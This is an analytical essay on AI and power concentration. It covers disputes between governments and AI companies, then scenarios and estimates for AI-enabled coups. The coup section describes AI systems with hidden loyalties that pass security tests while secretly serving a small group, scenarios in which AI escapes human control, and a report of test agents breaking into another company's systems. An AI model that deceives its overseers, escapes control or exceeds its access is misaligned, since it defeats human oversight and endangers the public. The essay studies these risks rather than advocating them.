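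China had leverage too, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chip-making machines and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce. China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A monopoly over chips gave the United States less leverage when China could withhold something that was also hard to replace.

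### Shares, government stakes and election money

Other efforts try to change who owns the companies or who makes the laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. A company would not have to sell machines or borrow to pay the tax, and the public would receive part of any later rise in the company's value. The proposal resembles the unexpected tax on existing capital that Korinek and Lockwood reject as impractical, and investors would have the same reason to fear another such tax.

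Shares would not necessarily bring control either. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the votes through a single special share, so a government could own a large part of the company and still lose every vote. To have control, the government would need voting rights written into the law. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026 and were very unlikely to pass such a tax, so for now the proposal matters mainly as a threat that a future majority might carry out.

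On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later, and by August 22 Intel had agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of which was grants Intel had already won but not yet received. Tan kept his job. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained more of a financial interest in Intel than control over it.

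Intel was in a weak position because it was losing money on manufacturing and needed the grants. A profitable company such as Nvidia would have been harder to push into such a deal, although Nvidia did agree to share its Chinese revenue. These cases suggest that a government can most easily get a stake in a company that needs money or a licence only the government can provide. The East India Company was also easier for Parliament to control once it needed a loan.

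Companies have tried to influence who governs. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour more regulation. These figures are from early in the campaign, so the total by November was probably higher.

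These sums are large for politics but small for the companies. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so $125 million would have covered less than three days. A company can therefore easily afford to buy political influence. But the AI companies disagreed with one another, so some of their spending may have cancelled out. Spending also does not guarantee results. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies wanted the ban. In December, Trump gave the industry some of what it had wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

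### China and countries without a leading developer

American companies can fight their government in public and survive. Anthropic won in one court, lost in another, and completed a record share sale while the case was still open. In 2020 the businessman Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they halted the share sale of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest up to then.

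Chinese AI companies rarely challenge the government openly. When China introduced rules on humanlike AI services in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their custom agents before the rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post. Leaving the country is also difficult. In January 2026 the government began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore.

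Chinese companies still have some influence, because officials need them for growth and for the contest with the United States. In February 2025, when the economy was weak, Xi invited Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a widely publicised meeting with business leaders. China's government can overrule any one company more easily than the American government can, but it also needs companies to keep investing.

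Most countries have no leading AI developer. When Fable 5 went offline, the British government had no vote on the decision, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, spoke of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. The investment might give Britain a better fallback, but it is less than 1% of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026.

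Smaller governments can still control access to their own markets. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Within days, xAI restricted the editing of such images, and both countries restored access within about a month. But the European Union, Britain and California were pressing xAI at the same time, and Indonesia and Malaysia probably could not have got the same result alone. xAI also gave up little by making the change they asked for.

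Countries with capital and cheap energy can also use them to get access to compute. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates offered both in an agreement with the United States to build a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and import American chips for it. The agreement gave the Emirates better access to compute than most countries, but the country still depended on American export licences and would have to accept American conditions on who could use the machines. Poorer countries cannot afford such a campus, and their markets are too small for developers to worry about losing them.

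### What decided these disputes

The outcomes of most of these disputes depended on how quickly each side could replace the other. Anthropic could not force the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, but Anthropic had enough other customers to refuse it. Texas had a queue of companies that wanted electricity. Nvidia's Chinese customers could turn to Huawei, whose chips were worse.

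Competition between developers strengthened the Pentagon by giving it a choice of suppliers, but it weakened the Fable ban because people could get similar capabilities from Chinese models. Broad access to AI among citizens played little visible part. People influenced events mainly in older ways, by complaining, voting, suing and working for the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had some influence because their employers needed their skills.

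States and companies also often gained together. Nvidia and the American government agreed to split revenue from China, and the accord's signatories got official approval while Trump avoided binding rules. Users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks and had no part in the talks that restored it.

These cases cannot show how often each side wins, because the public mostly hears about disputes in which someone refused. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to. The government issued no order, and neither side sued. If journalists had not learned of the request, the limited release would have looked like the company's own choice.

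If a government makes 100 requests and companies quietly comply with 90, only the other ten become public disputes. If companies win five of those, someone who studied only the public record would conclude that companies resist successfully half the time, when the true rate is 5%. The public record can also make a government look much stronger than it is, for example if officials drop 90 plans because they expect companies to invest less, and go ahead with ten that they can probably enforce. Minutes of private meetings, drafts of abandoned laws and unpublished contract terms would be better evidence than court cases, but historians usually see them only decades later.

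## Scenarios and probability estimates for seizures of power

Anthropic and the Pentagon took their dispute to court, but several writers have asked whether a leader with very capable AI could ignore the courts and take power by force. So far, anyone attempting this has needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom might refuse, whereas AI systems doing the same work might comply.

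### Why coups have needed so many people

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers didn't do it, and within three hours 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

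Refusing an order does not always prevent it from being carried out. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and went ahead, because the other generals obeyed.

The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes that researchers model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. An officer who joins a failed coup may go to prison, and so may one who resists a successful coup. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Democracies make this harder because most people expect the elected government to prevail, several institutions can block a decision, and professional soldiers consider coups wrong. According to the post, each of these protections depends on the plotters needing many people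 to cooperate.

Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If a coup needs 30 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the plot has only about a 21% chance of staying secret. With three officers, the chance is 86%. (This assumes that each officer decides independently.)

AI could remove both obstacles by making most of the plotters unnecessary. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that a robot army might tempt leaders to take control of the government. AI could also stay loyal longer than people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

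An AI system could also refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript, if its developer had trained it to obey the law. But unlike soldiers, who decide individually, copies of one model would probably all make the same decision.

Giving everyone AI would not solve this problem. *Against Against Handover*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if everyone owned an equally good AI system, the armed forces would still have to take orders from someone, and that a president who controlled them could stage a coup and then replace everyone's AI with systems loyal to him. That seems right if the armed forces no longer need people. While they still need pilots, mechanics and guards, citizens could use their own AI systems to reach those people and organise against a coup.

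### Loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI that outperforms top human experts could make coups easier. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist that military systems put the leader's commands above the law, and competition with other countries could lead armed forces to deploy such systems without adequate safeguards. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in the civil service could monitor opponents and spread propaganda. Strikes against the new ruler might fail, because AI could do the strikers' work.

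The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to follow the law but secretly serves a small group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger of this, especially if AI has already replaced their employees. A chief executive could then tell the company's AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without any other person knowing. If armed forces bought robots that ran on those models, the robots might pass every security test and still take part in a coup.

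The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as planning, persuasion, cyber attacks and weapons development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who already run their company and have unrestricted use of its next model, which they gradually begin to use for their own ends.

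Broad access directly reduces only this last risk. If courts, newspapers and rival firms have equally capable systems, they can fix their software before someone attacks it and look for the motives behind a persuasive proposal. But giving the public access to a model does not change whose orders the army's copy follows. Broad access could even make a hidden loyalty more dangerous, because a billion people might take advice from the compromised model.

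Broad access could still help indirectly, because researchers who hold a model's weights can examine it without the developer's permission. The computer scientist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, hopes that people will use each other's AI systems to check one another. This works best if the systems' developers do not share training data or staff, since otherwise the checker might have the same flaw as the model it checks. 80,000 Hours warns that hidden loyalties could be hard to detect even with rigorous testing.

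*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures that go beyond access to AI. It recommends that AI developers enforce rules against misuse and audit their models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. It also recommends sharing the most advanced systems with "multiple stakeholders", which could mean a legislature and a few rival firms rather than everyone.

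### How a short lead could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. She argues that this could stop protecting anyone once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a three-month lead would then represent far more progress.

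Suppose the amount of skilled work a developer's AI can do doubles at a constant rate. The table compares a leader with a rival three months behind and with an open-weight model six months behind.

| Time in which ability doubles | Leader compared with a rival 3 months behind | Leader compared with an open model 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
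| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

In the first row, customers could easily switch to the rival. In the last row, the rival might be unable to defend them against the leading company's AI. Cotra thinks the police and the armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company for protection from its own systems.

She describes two ways that company could abuse its position. It could sell the government AI that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. The second route seems harder because weapons need materials and factories, and a government that noticed could send in soldiers or cut off the electricity. The company would need either very fast progress or an inattentive government.

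### Selling every model that a company uses

Cotra is interested in a rule that would require AI companies to sell anyone whatever models they use internally, with a third party verifying compliance. She also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. The two proposals complement each other because broad access to the models would not change whom they obey.

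Besides giving others the same tool, the sale rule would give outsiders a far better chance of finding problems in a model than if only its developer could use it. The American government learned of the weakness in Fable 5 because researchers at another company, Amazon, had been able to test the model.

But a duty to sell access to a model does not determine how much a company must sell or at what price. Suppose the developer of the world's best model has enough compute to run a million copies, uses 900,000 itself and sells the use of the other 100,000. Every customer has access to the model, but the developer has nine times as much of its labour as all of them combined. The developer could also set a price that only a few customers could pay. An effective rule would therefore also have to cover quantity and price, and would start to resemble the regulation of an electricity company.

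The rule also conflicts with Cotra's own worry that trying to keep several companies at the same level would tighten the race and leave less time to make AI safe. Selling the leader's best model could have the same effect, since rivals could use it to do their own AI research. A company that is four months ahead can spend two months on safety work and keep its lead, but if sales cut that lead to one month, the same work would put it a month behind.

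However, a rule requiring companies to sell a model as soon as they use it might lead them to test it more thoroughly first, because the public would see its failures. That would slow the internal use of risky systems, which is where AI begins to feed back into AI research. Whether the rule helped safety would depend on which effect was stronger, and no country has tried it. Much would also depend on how the rule defined "use", since a developer has to run a model to test it.

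Misuse is a more serious difficulty. The rule would require developers to sell anyone a model that can find weaknesses in any software or help design a weapon, which without safeguards would give criminals those capabilities. If the law let developers add safeguards to the version they sold, their own staff would still have a model that didn't refuse requests, and so would keep exclusive access in the areas that matter most for a coup.

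Naam thinks broad access would do more good than harm because it gives people the tools to secure their own systems. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt faster, but thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He compares AI to the printing press and mobile phones rather than nuclear weapons, and says he would reconsider if he came to believe a model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. His case is fairly strong for software, which people can repair in days, but much weaker for a disease that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

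One compromise would be to offer the unrestricted model only to approved buyers, such as courts, legislatures, security agencies and competing developers. This would preserve much of the protection against a company with secret abilities, with less risk of misuse. But not everyone would have access, and whoever approved the buyers would have considerable power.

### Why a head of government may be the larger risk

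*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) is by the same team as *AI 2027*, a widely read pair of scenarios. Neither of those scenarios ended with a chief executive seizing power. In one, AI systems escaped human control, and in the other, the government partly nationalised AI and the chief executive became one of several members of a committee that oversaw it. The later paper nevertheless calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become, in effect, dictator of the world.

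In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company's executives gain power through the state without needing a coup. The fictional company, Apex AI, takes the lead in AI in 2029, and the American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of nine. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, these systems draft most proposals and decide what information the other members receive, always slightly in Apex's favour. Most citizens also use AI, but only weaker consumer versions, which tell them that a merger involving Apex is in the national interest.

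*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) tries to estimate how likely such routes are. The research group Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, published the article in its newsletter on November 26, 2026. The author, who posts online as nonplus, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes led only by the heads of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points of this, and routes involving a head of government account for more than half.

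The two routes rated most likely both involve heads of government. An autocracy could overtake the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy could team up with a leading AI company. nonplus rates company heads lower mainly because a company's own government can notice the company's growing power and intervene. A head of government already commands the armed forces and the police. If that leader works with the company, the company no longer faces its main obstacle, and the leader gains an AI workforce.

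The disputes of 2026 give this argument some support. The American government took Anthropic's best public model away from every customer three days after its release, and Anthropic had no comparable way to stop the government. But a government can only stop activity it knows about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI says it took about a week to connect the attack to its agents. Officials outside a company may take even longer to learn what its systems are doing.

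The argument also means that a remedy for one risk can worsen the other. If a government had more power to inspect AI companies and take them over, it could stop a dangerous chief executive more easily, but a dangerous president could use the same power. A reader of Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the executive branch would then decide what the most advanced AI is trained to do. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei told CBS a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democracies. He also has an interest in that answer, because he heads a company that the American government has tried to punish.

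### Doubts about a decisive lead

Naam doubts that one developer will win the whole market. He argues that customers can easily switch between language models. Lock-in helped operating systems dominate because people chose the system that ran the programs everyone else used, but he argues that language models lack this effect. This is a good reason to expect several AI companies to survive if they improve at similar speeds. But it doesn't rebut Cotra's argument, because a company whose AI sped up its research could pull ahead even without lock-in.

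80,000 Hours, which considers the danger serious, gives reasons why a lead in AI might not last. AI's acceleration of AI research might fade quickly, letting others catch up. Developers might also rely less on very large training runs and more on giving models extra computing time to answer, which could allow many more companies to compete.

Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot accelerate, making the other half a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall pace. The leader would then gain much less from its better AI than the last row of the table suggests. However, a company with more compute could run more experiments at once, so this limit might favour the companies that already have the most compute.

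Another doubt is how quickly people would put such systems to use. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* contrasts the way technologies spread in the real world with the "frictionless environments" of spreadsheets and science fiction. Its two writers have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe and say they have no special knowledge of AI, but armies clearly have such friction. Someone has to build the robots, train units to work with them, and repair them. That would take years, during which a coup would still need soldiers.

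Slow adoption would make a military coup harder by delaying an automated army, but it might also leave a government further behind a company that used its own models from the first day. The sceptics' case is strongest if progress inside the AI companies is gradual too. People can check this in advance by watching whether the gap between the leading developers widens as AI does more of their research.

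### What the probabilities can and cannot show

The 23% figure applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If the first has an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, the overall probability would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%, and about 3% for routes led only by company heads. Power could also become concentrated in other ways if either assumption fails, so 9% is not an estimate of the total risk.

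The second assumption is a large one. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) puts the odds of AI taking over at roughly even if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. If AI did take over, it would matter much less which humans had hoped to be in charge.

The estimates are also one author's judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a question into parts can expose a hidden assumption, but the inputs are still guesses. If the author overestimates how quickly AI will speed up AI research, for example, the estimates for several routes may all be too high, and the errors will not cancel out.

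*concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a very different estimate, with a more than 50% chance that the world is on course for stable autocracy by default. It uses a simulation in which the time to prevent this runs out around 2027. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because an autocracy can have far more than 25 people in charge, so comparing such numbers without their definitions can mislead.

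Agreement among these works would not be strong evidence either, because few people study the subject and many of them know one another. Rose Hadshar, for example, is a researcher at Forethought who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and wrote the 80,000 Hours article containing the Apex scenario. If several of these works rank the same danger highly, that may reflect shared discussions more than separate investigations.

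Forecasters have no useful record of similar events to correct their estimates. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to 80,000 Hours, but all of those democracies had human soldiers. A detailed scenario can show that a route to power has no obvious gap, but it can also make that route seem more likely than it is. If a scenario needs six steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has about a 26% chance overall. Many different scenarios could still lead to a seizure of power, so the total risk can be higher than the risk from any one of them.

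The estimates are more useful for comparing routes to a seizure of power than as individual probabilities. A reader who accepts nonplus's ranking but doubts every number still has reason to worry about a president working with an AI company, not only about a company acting alone. A reader who disagrees with an estimate can also identify the step they dispute, such as whether a government would notice a company's growing power in time.

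These estimates do not show how much broad access would reduce the risk. That would require two estimates for each route, one with broad access and one without. If broad access halved the risk from company heads acting alone and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 23% to 19%. But if it also helped an autocracy catch up with the democracies, and that raised the risk by 4 percentage points, the total would return to 23%.
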